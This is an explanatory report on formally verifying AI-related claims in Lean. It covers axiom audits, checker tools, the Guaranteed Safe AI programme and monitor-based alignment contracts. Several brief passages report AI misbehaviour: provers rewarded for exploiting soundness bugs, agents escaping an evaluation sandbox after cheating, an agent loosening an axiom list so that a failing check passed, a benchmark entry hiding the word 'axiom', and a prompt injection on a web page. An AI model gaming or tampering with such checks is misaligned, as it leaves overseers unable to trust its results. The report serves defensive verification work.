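| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

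Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Otherwise someone could have altered a definition that the statement relies on.

A few entries on his page record incomplete checks that could be misread as failures. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 did not check the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types, not because they found an error. The newer con-leche handled it. The official kernel had replayed every file but had not finished checking the exported proof, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. By the next day it had accepted the export, and comparator had confirmed the statement. Dozens of people had also compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof.

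Alpöge's project uses Lean 4.33.1, the patch that fixed Selsam's three bugs. That version still contains the string error, but exploiting it requires native evaluation, which the axiom audit ruled out.

People did have to read the statement, which is a short definition in Mathlib called `RiemannHypothesis`. It states that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except for the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, the one point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition and the ones it depends on.

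*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim, so nobody had to read the rest. One file defines the four related statements, and the other proves all five theorems by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files.

### How much this matters for verified AI

Soundness bugs are a small worry when nobody is trying to fool the proof checker. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Selsam's three bugs require a deliberately constructed input and don't threaten developers who check only their own code. A team that proves a bound on its own network is much more likely to have exported the wrong network or misstated the property, and rechecking the proof with extra kernels would catch neither mistake.

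AI provers are a harder case because developers may train them by rewarding any proof that Lean accepts. A model that found a soundness bug by chance during training would get the same reward as one that found a real proof, and could learn to look for more bugs. AI agents have cheated on other kinds of tasks. Kang and Kim write that most of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a security evaluation in July 2026 had already cheated to get the answer to their task.

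*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) describes a $256 bet on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts. Max, who has a background in formal methods and cybersecurity, predicts that within a year someone will publish such a proof that passes comparator and that experienced Lean users examine for at least 48 hours before finding the flaw. He argues that training of this kind regularly produces models that cheat, and that soundness bugs can be clever and well hidden enough that experts miss them.

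Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tactics and similar programs for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects AI to find and exploit more bugs, and he worries about small tricks hidden in enormous proofs. But he thinks people will notice such tricks quickly. The exported proof is inert data, so investigators can safely examine it in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to look wrong when checked another way. For example, writing out the faulty declaration from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel.

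Thomas's argument seems stronger for a famous theorem than for a routine safety proof. Dozens of people checked the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but nobody would check the thousandth certificate for a new version of a network as closely, so routine proofs need automatic checks. The danger is partly hypothetical so far, since Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

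The automatic checks are fast enough to use routinely. If con-leche can check the Riemann proof in a few minutes on a large machine, most projects can run several kernels. Native evaluation is an obstacle, though developers may be tempted to use it to run a certificate checker on a large network. Other kernels have no access to Lean's compiler, so they can't confirm its answers and can only accept or reject the resulting axiom. Developers who want independent confirmation have to let the kernel do the computation, which is slower and may exceed another checker's limits, as happened at first with lean4lean on five files of the Riemann proof.

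## Running an axiom audit in a project

Checking one theorem takes a single `#print axioms` command. A project with hundreds of theorems, which people or AI agents change every day, needs the check to run automatically after each change. A full audit has seven steps:

1. Match each published claim to a Lean declaration.
2. Fix the exact versions of Lean and all libraries.
3. Build the project from a clean copy.
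4. Collect the transitive axioms of every matched declaration.
5. Compare them with a list of permitted axioms.
6. Make the build fail if any other axiom appears.
7. Publish the output, with the versions and commands that produced it.

### Matching claims to declarations

Programs can do most of an axiom audit, but a person has to check that each Lean theorem matches the paper's claim, because auditing the wrong theorem doesn't support that claim. *Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (Watanabe, 2026), a paper about an algorithm that estimates probabilities in a network of linked variables, is a good example of how to document the match. A table gives the final Lean declaration for each of the three main theorems and the file that contains it. The paper also lists the results that are not in Lean, including a worked example with 18 variables whose numbers come from separate interval-arithmetic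 code. Several of the Lean proofs use different arguments from the written ones, so they support the theorems but not every step of the paper's own proofs.

Such a list is especially useful when a paper mixes proofs with measurements. Ordinary attention scores how well a query vector q matches a key vector k by computing qᵀk, up to scaling. Gokden (2026), in *Power Law Graph Attention*, studies a variant that computes qᵀGk, where the network generates the matrix G from its input. Lean has checked a proof that this variant is the same as ordinary attention when G is the identity matrix. The more surprising claim is that G hardly depends on the input in some trained models, so a program could compute it once and reuse it. This claim is based on measurements, in which G varied by about one part in a million or less on the inputs tested.

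Gokden includes tables that list, for each Lean file, what the kernel has checked and what appears only in prose. Without them, someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean proofs might think the proofs covered both claims. For example, Lean has checked that softmax weights add up to 1, but not the bound on how quickly they change with the scores. Gokden adds that the Lean proofs could not have exposed a mistake in the measurement code.

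*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies when an input, such as a sensor, can be removed without changing any of a system's decisions. Footnotes link individual statements to Lean declarations, and a supplement separates the Lean proofs from pen-and-paper proofs and from Python programs that check small cases exhaustively. The paper reports that one digit classifier needs 15 of its 16 image blocks to keep all its decisions. An axiom audit does not apply to this result because it comes from a Python program.

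### Fixing the versions and building

Two files usually fix the versions: `lean-toolchain` names the Lean release, and `lake-manifest.json` records the exact revision of each library. Without them, a later build might use a changed definition from Mathlib, and the published audit would describe a slightly different theorem from the one in that build. Building from a clean copy matters because compiled files from an earlier build can hide the fact that the current source no longer compiles.

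A "clean" build rarely recompiles Mathlib. The first step in Watanabe's instructions is to download a compiled copy, which saves a lot of time but means trusting whoever compiled it.

A project that stays on one Lean version also keeps that version's bugs. Lu and colleagues used AI agents to formalize part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem from quantum computing. They used Lean 4.31.0 for the library and 4.32.0 for a separate check with comparator. Both versions predate the kernel fixes of July and August 2026. The risk is small for a proof that wasn't written to exploit a bug, but it would be sensible to repeat the checks on a current version and publish both results.

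### The check in code

Here is a small audit for the toy image classifier:

```lean
import Lean
import Classifier
open Lean

def permitted : List Name := [``propext, ``Classical.choice, ``Quot.sound]
def published : List Name := [``always_cat]

run_cmd
  for thm in published do
    let found ← collectAxioms thm
    logInfo m!"{thm}: {found}"
    let extra := found.filter fun a => !permitted.contains a
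    unless extra.isEmpty do
      throwError "{thm} uses axioms that are not permitted: {extra}"
```

For each published theorem, the program collects and prints the axioms, then filters out the permitted ones. If any remain, it raises an error, which stops any build that includes this file. With the original classifier, the error lists `pixel_max` and `sorryAx`. The double backticks make Lean check that each name exists, so the build also fails if someone renames or deletes `always_cat`.

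Coelho (2026), in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4*, uses a stricter method for some theorems. The file contains the expected output, and the `#guard_msgs` command compares it with what Lean prints:

```lean
/-- info: 'excluded_middle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound] -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms excluded_middle
```

This build fails whenever a theorem's list of axioms changes, even if the change is harmless, as when a new proof no longer needs choice. These false alarms are a small nuisance, but the expected lists are in the source, so readers can see each theorem's axioms without running anything.

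### Permitted and forbidden lists

An audit could instead search for forbidden axioms, but its author would have to list every suspicious name in advance. A custom axiom can have any name, and Lean's own names change, as they did for native evaluation in version 4.29. On later versions, a proof can use native evaluation without `Lean.ofReduceBool` appearing in its axiom list.

A permitted list doesn't have this problem, because it rejects names nobody anticipated. Coelho uses Lean 4.35.0 and Watanabe uses a pre-release of 4.36.0, and both audits permit only the three standard axioms. Watanabe also reports that no declaration depends on `native_decide`. The audit supports this, since the axiom for a native computation would have made the build fail.

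Lu and colleagues use both methods. Their build contains 68 checks that a declaration uses only the standard axioms and 228 weaker checks that reject only `sorryAx`. On Lean 4.31.0, a lemma that used native evaluation would pass a weaker check, and the project's search for `axiom` commands in the source would also miss it because the tactic creates its axiom while it runs. The main theorem is unaffected because its strict check covers every lemma it depends on. The gap affects only results that no strictly checked theorem uses.

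Searching source files for forbidden words is an even weaker check. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, describes an entry in a benchmark for AI provers that assembled the word "axiom" from two pieces while Lean was running. The complete word never appeared in the file, but Lean still recorded the new declaration as an axiom, so a search of the transitive axioms would find it.

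### What four projects cover

| Project | What the axiom audit covers | Further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Finance library | 1,111 named constants | Tests for banned words and bundled assumptions |
| Belief propagation | All 6,709 declarations in one namespace | A list of results outside Lean |
| Attention model | Every exported theorem | Tables of what Lean has not checked |
| MIP\* = RE | 68 strict checks and 228 checks for `sorry` | Scans for suspicious hypotheses and names |

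Whether an audit could miss a published claim is a better measure of its strength than these counts. Checking one main theorem also covers every lemma its proof uses, and Watanabe's 6,709 declarations include private and automatically generated ones.

Watanabe's method makes this unlikely for the main theorems. The audit inspects every declaration whose name begins with `BetheGeometry.Response`, so it automatically includes new theorems in that namespace. It covers other files in the repository only if something in the namespace depends on them.

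Coelho starts from the claims instead. The finance library has a catalogue of 804 results, and a program finds every library constant that their proofs cite. This gives 929 constants, plus 29 from other libraries that the catalogue restates. Adding a hand-picked list of 411 important constants, some of which were already counted, brings the total to 1,111.

Including the 29 outside constants was a good decision because the library builds on a Brownian motion package that still contains `sorry`s. The audit shows that no audited constant depends on any of those `sorry`s, which a search of the finance library's own files couldn't have shown.

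The library's index contains 5,793 theorems, most of which are not on either list. Listed theorems depend on many of these, so the axiom check covers them too, but Coelho acknowledges that the rest have no axiom check. A search for words such as `sorry` and `native_decide` still covers the rest. Someone who wants to use one of them should run `#print axioms` on it first.

Coelho also has rules for assumptions that don't appear in the axiom list. A result that the catalogue presents as fully proved must not rely on a structure that contains an unproved assumption, and its proof must not hold merely by definition. Twenty of the 804 results fall short of a full proof and are labelled accordingly. In eleven of them, the textbook's conclusion is a field of a structure, and the proof only extracts that field. The labels are necessary because an axiom audit would pass all eleven.

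### The MIP\* = RE audit and control of the list

Lu and colleagues introduced their audit in April 2026, after an automated review found that a theorem depended on a classical result whose proof was only a `sorry`. They removed the faulty change, made the unproved result an explicit hypothesis, and added an axiom check to the build. The result was still unproved, but it no longer appeared in the axiom list.

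Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot detect such hypotheses, so they rely on other checks. Besides the scan for hypotheses that repeat the conclusion, a program looks for words such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions", which the agents often used for unfinished steps, in the theorems that correspond to the paper's claims. Lu and colleagues later ran this program on older versions of the library and found 63 such declarations in the version from 6 May. The number fell to zero on 11 May, the day the search became compulsory.

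That result is useful, but a text search can't show that the mathematics is finished. The agents proved a lemma needed for one of these theorems only after the count had reached zero. The search would also miss an unproved assumption whose name didn't contain any of the search terms.

An AI agent once loosened the project's expected axiom list so that a failing check would pass, though the change never reached the main branch. Whoever writes the proofs, whether a person or an agent, should therefore not control the list.

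Lu and colleagues already apply this principle to their AI reviewers. The reviewers' instructions come from the protected main branch, so an agent can't propose new instructions and have its own work judged by them. The axiom list, the audit program, the list of published theorems and the version files should have the same protection. Otherwise an agent could leave the permitted axioms unchanged but remove a theorem that would fail the audit. A person who didn't write the proof should approve any change to these files. This would take little time for the axiom list, since an ordinary mathematical project should almost never need to add a fourth axiom.

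People outside the project, such as customers or regulators, shouldn't have to rely on the developers' axiom list. They can keep their own list and run the audit on their own machines. Lu and colleagues make this easier by exporting the main theorem's statement, with all the project definitions it depends on, to a single file that imports only Mathlib. They have also registered the proof with the Palomar Registry, which checks it again and publishes the exact statement.

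### Faster checking with AXLE

Training an AI prover can require thousands of proof checks at a time, and a full comparator run for each would be slow. AXLE, a free service from the company Axiom Math, is designed for this workload. Its `verify_proof` tool takes a trusted statement and a proposed proof, and rejects the proof if

- it contains `sorry`,
- it uses an axiom other than the three standard ones,
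- its theorem doesn't match the trusted statement, or
- it contains a declaration marked `unsafe`, which can bypass Lean's normal rules.

Like comparator, AXLE therefore catches changed definitions. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged, and then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. AXLE rejects the proof because this `sqrt` is not Mathlib's.

AXLE saves time by keeping Mathlib loaded and by not checking the finished declarations again. Xin and colleagues compared it with comparator and SafeVerify, another strict checker, on 1,000 requests from real users:

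| Tool | Median time | Requests decided within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 99.9% |
| comparator | 95.7 s | 93.8% |

AXLE and comparator agreed on all 938 requests that comparator finished, rejecting 880 and accepting 58. This agreement is weaker evidence than the total suggests, because only the 58 accepted proofs could reveal the dangerous error, which is accepting a bad proof. With no errors in 58 cases, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 5%. A difference in how Lean names private declarations, not a fault in the proofs, led SafeVerify to reject seven proofs that AXLE accepted.

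Xin and colleagues acknowledge that AXLE assumes every declaration went through the kernel in the normal way, so it accepts a malicious file that inserts an unchecked "proof" of `False`. A kernel replay would reject that file. They have not seen such files in their users' requests, but they recommend a stricter checker for code from people who might be hostile.

A model in training may not belong with the harmless users, since training can reward it for exploiting a gap in the checker. A sensible compromise would be to check every attempt with AXLE and send only the accepted proofs to comparator. In the sample above, about 6% of the requests would have gone to comparator.

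### Costs and false comfort

Once a project compiles, collecting its axioms adds very little work. Xin and colleagues report that even AXLE's full set of checks takes only slightly longer than compiling the file. Replaying every proof through the kernel takes more work. Coelho does this once a month in six parallel jobs. At an earlier stage, the replay couldn't finish because every file imported all of Mathlib, so Coelho had to narrow the imports. The finance library also uses comparator with several kernels, but only for one important theorem and a related example.

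Automatic checks produce some false alarms too. Over about two months, three of the MIP\* = RE project's other checks ran 4,113 times on proposed changes and failed 49 times. Faults such as timeouts caused 42 of the failures, and the other seven pointed to a problem in the Lean code or its documentation. Lu and colleagues explain that reviewers and agents had usually found such problems earlier.

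The larger demand is for human attention, or at least careful review, which an axiom audit cannot replace. Of the 21,651 review comments and reports in that project, 55% concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. At the end, one of the original paper's authors checked the main statement, and the team read the definitions it depends on, down to Lean's basic ones.

Coelho's library shows what can happen when a bad statement gets past every automatic check. One of its theorems concerns the binomial model, in which a share price moves up or down by a fixed factor at each of n steps. As n grows, the model's price for an option approaches the price from the well-known Black–Scholes formula. Let T be the total time, h = T/n the length of a step, σ the volatility and r the interest rate. To rule out risk-free profits, the growth of cash must lie between the two possible movements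 of the share:

$$e^{-\sigma\sqrt h} < e^{rh} < e^{\sigma\sqrt h}.$$

The theorem assumed this for every natural number n, including 0. Lean defines T/0 as 0, so at n = 0 the condition becomes 1 < 1 < 1, which is false. No market could satisfy the hypothesis, so the theorem was vacuously true. An earlier version of Coelho's paper had described the theorem as checked from end to end. Someone found the mistake by reading the theorem's statement.

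The repaired theorem requires the condition only for n ≥ 1. Taking logarithms turns the condition into |r|√h < σ. Since h ≤ T, this holds for every such n whenever |r|√T < σ. Coelho also proved this in Lean, confirming that the theorem now applies to real cases.

A correct theorem can also have a misleading description. The library once described a theorem as calculating the integral ∫B dB, where B is Brownian motion, a standard model of random movement. The Lean statement gives the right value for the integral of a certain process, but doesn't state that this process is B. Coelho now has a test that rejects some such descriptions, and relies on reviewers to find the others. AI reviewers compare every changed description with its Lean statement, and a test allows at most twelve new results between reviews.

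A record of past checks can be misleading. For each catalogued result, Coelho stores a fingerprint of the code and the versions used when the result last passed, and any change marks the result as out of date. The automatic build confirms that these records are current, but not that anyone repeated the verification. A reader who needs that assurance has to rerun the build.

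## From a theorem to a claim about a deployed system

Rerunning a project's build and getting a clean axiom audit shows that Lean accepts the theorem. Concluding from this that an AI system behaves safely requires six premises, most of which concern things outside Lean.

### Six premises

Suppose a company sells a driver-assistance system in which a neural network labels road signs. It has a Lean theorem that small changes to certain photographs of stop signs don't change the label, and it wants to conclude that the system handles stop signs safely. The company needs every premise in this table:

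| Premise | Evidence that could support it | What the axiom audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | The kernel's check, repeated by independent checkers | It exposes `sorry`, but it relies on the kernel |
| The axioms are true | Proofs that replace them, expert review, tests | It lists them |
| The hypotheses hold in deployment | Proofs, measurements, checks while the system runs | Nothing, unless a final theorem gets them from axioms |
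| The specification captures safety | Review by people who know the hazards, accident records, bad cases that it ought to exclude | Nothing |
| The modelled system is the one that runs | File fingerprints, proofs about the translation, comparisons of outputs | Only assumptions that someone declared as axioms |
| The world stays within the model | Field data, monitoring | Nothing |

We can use mathematics to determine whether a proof is valid and whether a hypothesis about the numbers in a parameter file is true, and often to replace a doubtful axiom with a theorem. But no proof can establish that stop signs in the rain look like the photographs the theorem covers, or that resistance to tiny pixel changes is what drivers need.

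The argument fails if any premise is false, although the system may still happen to be safe. The chance that at least one premise is false is at least the largest single doubt and at most the sum of all six. If the company's doubt is one in a million about the kernel and 5% about the camera images, checking the proof with more kernels will barely reduce that chance, and the money would be better spent on collecting photographs.

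The July 2026 break-out from OpenAI's evaluation environment shows how a system can differ from its model. The designers treated the environment's package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the agents found they could also make it send other requests. As Kang and Kim point out, a proof that the modelled environment was secure would have been valid, and the agents would still have got out. Many people examine Lean's kernel and logic because all its users share them, but the match between model and system is new for each deployment, and attackers test it directly.

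### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, a group of 17 researchers proposed a way to extend such arguments much further into the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
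- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

The robustness theorem needs no world model because it only relates a network's inputs to its outputs. But harm usually depends on what those outputs cause in the world. For example, whether "turn left" is a safe command depends on what is to the left, so a proof that it is safe needs a description of the road.

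Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The guarantee they want can be a probability. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps in the world model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

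$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

For a thousand steps and ε = 0.001, this is about 37%. With ε = 0.000001, it is 99.9%. The proof is the same in both cases, so the value of the guarantee depends on ε, and the evidence for ε has to come from observation.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
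|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics |
| Specification | 1: human judges' impressions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |

Level 5 for world models requires no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The Lean policy in LeanGuard, which checks a shop agent's tool calls, seems to fit level 3 for specifications. The high levels describe goals, and the grades don't indicate how likely anyone is to reach them.

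### What ARIA has built since

ARIA, a British government research agency, took up the plan in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann has since taken over. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that the original aim was to show frontier AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify what it does.

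ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning track and moved the track's £18 million into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

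The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, reports that the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems but let the existing projects finish. One of those teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists active theoretical projects on certifying AI agents at Oxford and on certificates for systems with random behaviour at Birmingham.

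A firewall is a much easier target than a general-purpose AI, since engineers can define precisely which messages it should let through. The change of direction is only weak evidence that the original plan was technically impossible, because ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics. But the programme will now provide less evidence about the hardest parts of the plan.

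The best precedent Ammann cites is also conventional software. HACMS, an American military programme, used verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. They withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. This is strong support for proofs about well-specified software, but we can't infer from it whether anyone can model a hospital or a conversation well enough.

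### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter of the plan, names critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive. Both critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that a proposal that depends on modelling human biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

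Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to this kind of objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not misleading. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate prediction is possible. And every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, which are at least explicit in a world model. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, adds that the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

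The point about assumptions is right and also applies to testing, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound would be useful. A valid bound of 37% would not reassure anyone. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. An AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

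Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest accounting for people by specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. This seems to be the hardest case for the plan. If the set includes nearly everything a person might do, almost no advice is provably safe, since somebody could react badly to any sentence. A narrower set may leave out the weaknesses that a manipulative AI would look for.

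Safety is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Harm" has disputed borderline cases, and whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the recipient. Checking the weaker requirement that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using simpler substitutes for harm where these exist, or several specifications at once. Substitutes work well for a robot arm, which can be required to keep a minimum distance from people. For open-ended advice, a substitute that is easy to formalise will probably miss important cases.

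Another objection is that frontier models are too large to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the verifier can check an AI's output instead of the AI, so the model can remain a black box. LeanGuard and PerMIT, which protects an agent's memory, already do something like this. This approach works only where somebody can write down what an acceptable output is, which is possible for refunds but not yet for most advice.

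Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he argues that it is no substitute for work on AI safety and that a plan to build such software instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. The commenter who asked about psychology also wanted to know what fraction of valuable work would remain if AI did only tasks that people could formally verify. A credible estimate would help greatly in judging the plan.

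The guarantee in Guaranteed Safe AI holds only while the world matches the model, so Ammann's thesis includes monitoring to check whether new observations are consistent with the model. Some critics see a contradiction in combining proofs with monitoring. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one wrote that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

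### Alignment Contracts

A narrower approach is to put a monitor around the agent and prove something about the monitor. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, do this for agents that test websites for security weaknesses. Such an agent has to be able to attack its client's site but must not attack anyone else's.

In their example, the agent may visit only subdomains of example.com and may use only GET and HEAD requests, which normally read data without changing it. It may make at most 10,000 requests and may send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. A contract C turns these rules into conditions on events such as network requests. The monitor checks each proposed event against the contract and the events it has already allowed, then allows or blocks the new one. If a page on the client's site contains a hidden instruction to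 send the findings to evil.com, the agent may try to obey, but the monitor blocks the request.

Let P be any finite list of events that the agent proposes, and let Run(P) be the events that the monitor allows. The main theorem is

$$\forall P:\quad \mathrm{Run}_C(P)\ \text{satisfies}\ C .$$

The proof is by induction on the list of events. An empty list satisfies the contract, a blocked event changes nothing, and an allowed event has just passed every check. The proof needs no assumption about the agent, so the theorem holds even if the language model is malicious.

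Lean derives this theorem, but applying it to a real agent requires what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. The deployment has to ensure that

- every real action covered by the contract produces a correct event,
- every event reaches the monitor before the action happens, and a blocked action cannot happen anyway, and
- each event declares all the transfers of data that the contract is meant to control.

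These obligations aren't in the axiom list, and they aren't among the theorem's hypotheses either, because the theorem is about lists of events, not real networks. An auditor could read the whole Lean statement and still miss them, so it helps that David and colleagues list them separately and mark the assumption as external in their table of theorems.

The evidence for these obligations has to come from engineering. For instance, a monitor in the operating system can detect where an encrypted connection goes but not whether it carries a GET request or a forbidden POST request. The monitor therefore has to sit where it can read the request, such as in the agent's web tool. Reviewers can examine this design, and testers can look for ways to bypass it.

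The Lean code also includes a small model of a deployment, with a flag that records whether the monitor is in place. David and colleagues prove that if every change to the system preserves the flag, the allowed events continue to satisfy the contract. A person still has to check whether the flag is correct for the real system.

The contract may also be too weak. In the example, an event records the website and the type of request but not the rest of the address. If the client's site had a badly designed page that deleted an account in response to a GET request, the monitor would let the agent open that page. An agent could also hide stolen data in the content of a permitted request, a case David and colleagues explicitly exclude from the guarantee. They haven't measured how much useful work an agent can do under such a contract.

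### Evidence for oracle assumptions

Better engineering cannot establish that a language model has judged a text correctly. For each of these oracle assumptions, Koomullil asks for a precise statement of what is assumed, test results, a range of valid inputs and a schedule for retesting. For the support scores, for example, the assumption is that they are correct for every claim and passage, and the valid inputs are documents from the tested field, in passages of a length that the scoring model saw in training.

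The testing schedule depends on the oracle. Support scores need new tests every month, while paraphrases need new tests every three months and whenever the model that writes the paraphrases changes. The assumption that repeated samples from a model are independent needs evidence on every call. Koomullil considers a system without this evidence "not auditable", even if all its Lean checks pass.

This is a sensible procedure, and part of it can run automatically. A program can reject a passage that is too long, but a person may have to decide whether a document belongs to the tested field.

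However, the assertion covers every score, while tests can show that 99% of scores are right. If an answer has 20 claims and the system compares each with five passages, it needs 100 scores, so a 1% error rate would produce an average of one wrong score per answer. Many of these errors won't affect the decision to release the answer, but some could. The documentation should therefore also include the measured error rate, the highest acceptable rate, and an estimate of how often an error changes the decision.

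### Two reports of the same result

Here are two reports that the road-sign company might publish about its network, SignNet. The network and all the figures are invented. The short report is one sentence: "SignNet is formally verified in Lean."

The longer one is:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Property | For each of 412 listed photographs of stop signs, changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label "stop" |
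| Photographs without a proof | 88 of the 500 tried: the checker could not decide 71, and SignNet mislabels the other 17 |
| Model version | SignNet 2.3, with the fingerprint of its parameter file |
| Proof | Theorem `stop_robust`, Lean 4.36.0, with source code and build instructions |
| Arithmetic | Exact scores have a margin of at least 0.02; the car computes with 32-bit floats |
| Axioms | The three standard ones and `stop_robust._native.native_decide.ax_1` |
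| Hypothesis | Each score the car computes is within 0.005 of its exact value |
| Tested, not proved | Rounding: the largest error on a million images was 0.0004. Export: the verified graph and the car's program gave the same label on 10,000 photographs. Road trial: the system recognised 98% of stop signs by day and 91% at night |
| Not covered by the proof | Stickers, rain, damaged signs, camera faults |
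| Next review | 1 June 2027, or after any change to the network, chip or camera |

Both reports are true, and both could describe the same theorem. Someone who reads the short one can only ask what "verified" means. The longer one allows much more specific questions:

- Does the parameter file in the car have the published fingerprint?
- Who chose the 500 photographs, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
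- The extra axiom shows that compiled code ran the certificate checker. Could the kernel repeat the calculation, even if it takes all night?
- The margin of 0.02 is more than twice the permitted error of 0.005, so the label survives rounding if the hypothesis holds. But the rounding test used ordinary images. Has anyone searched for images that make the error as large as possible, as an attacker would?
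- Did the export test include dark photographs, which the car's program might process differently?
- A sticker changes some pixels by far more than 1/255. What evidence is there that SignNet can cope with one?

The longer report also shows that the system missed 9% of stop signs at night. A buyer worried about this should ask for better night-time training data or a second sensor, because a stronger theorem about the 412 photographs wouldn't help.
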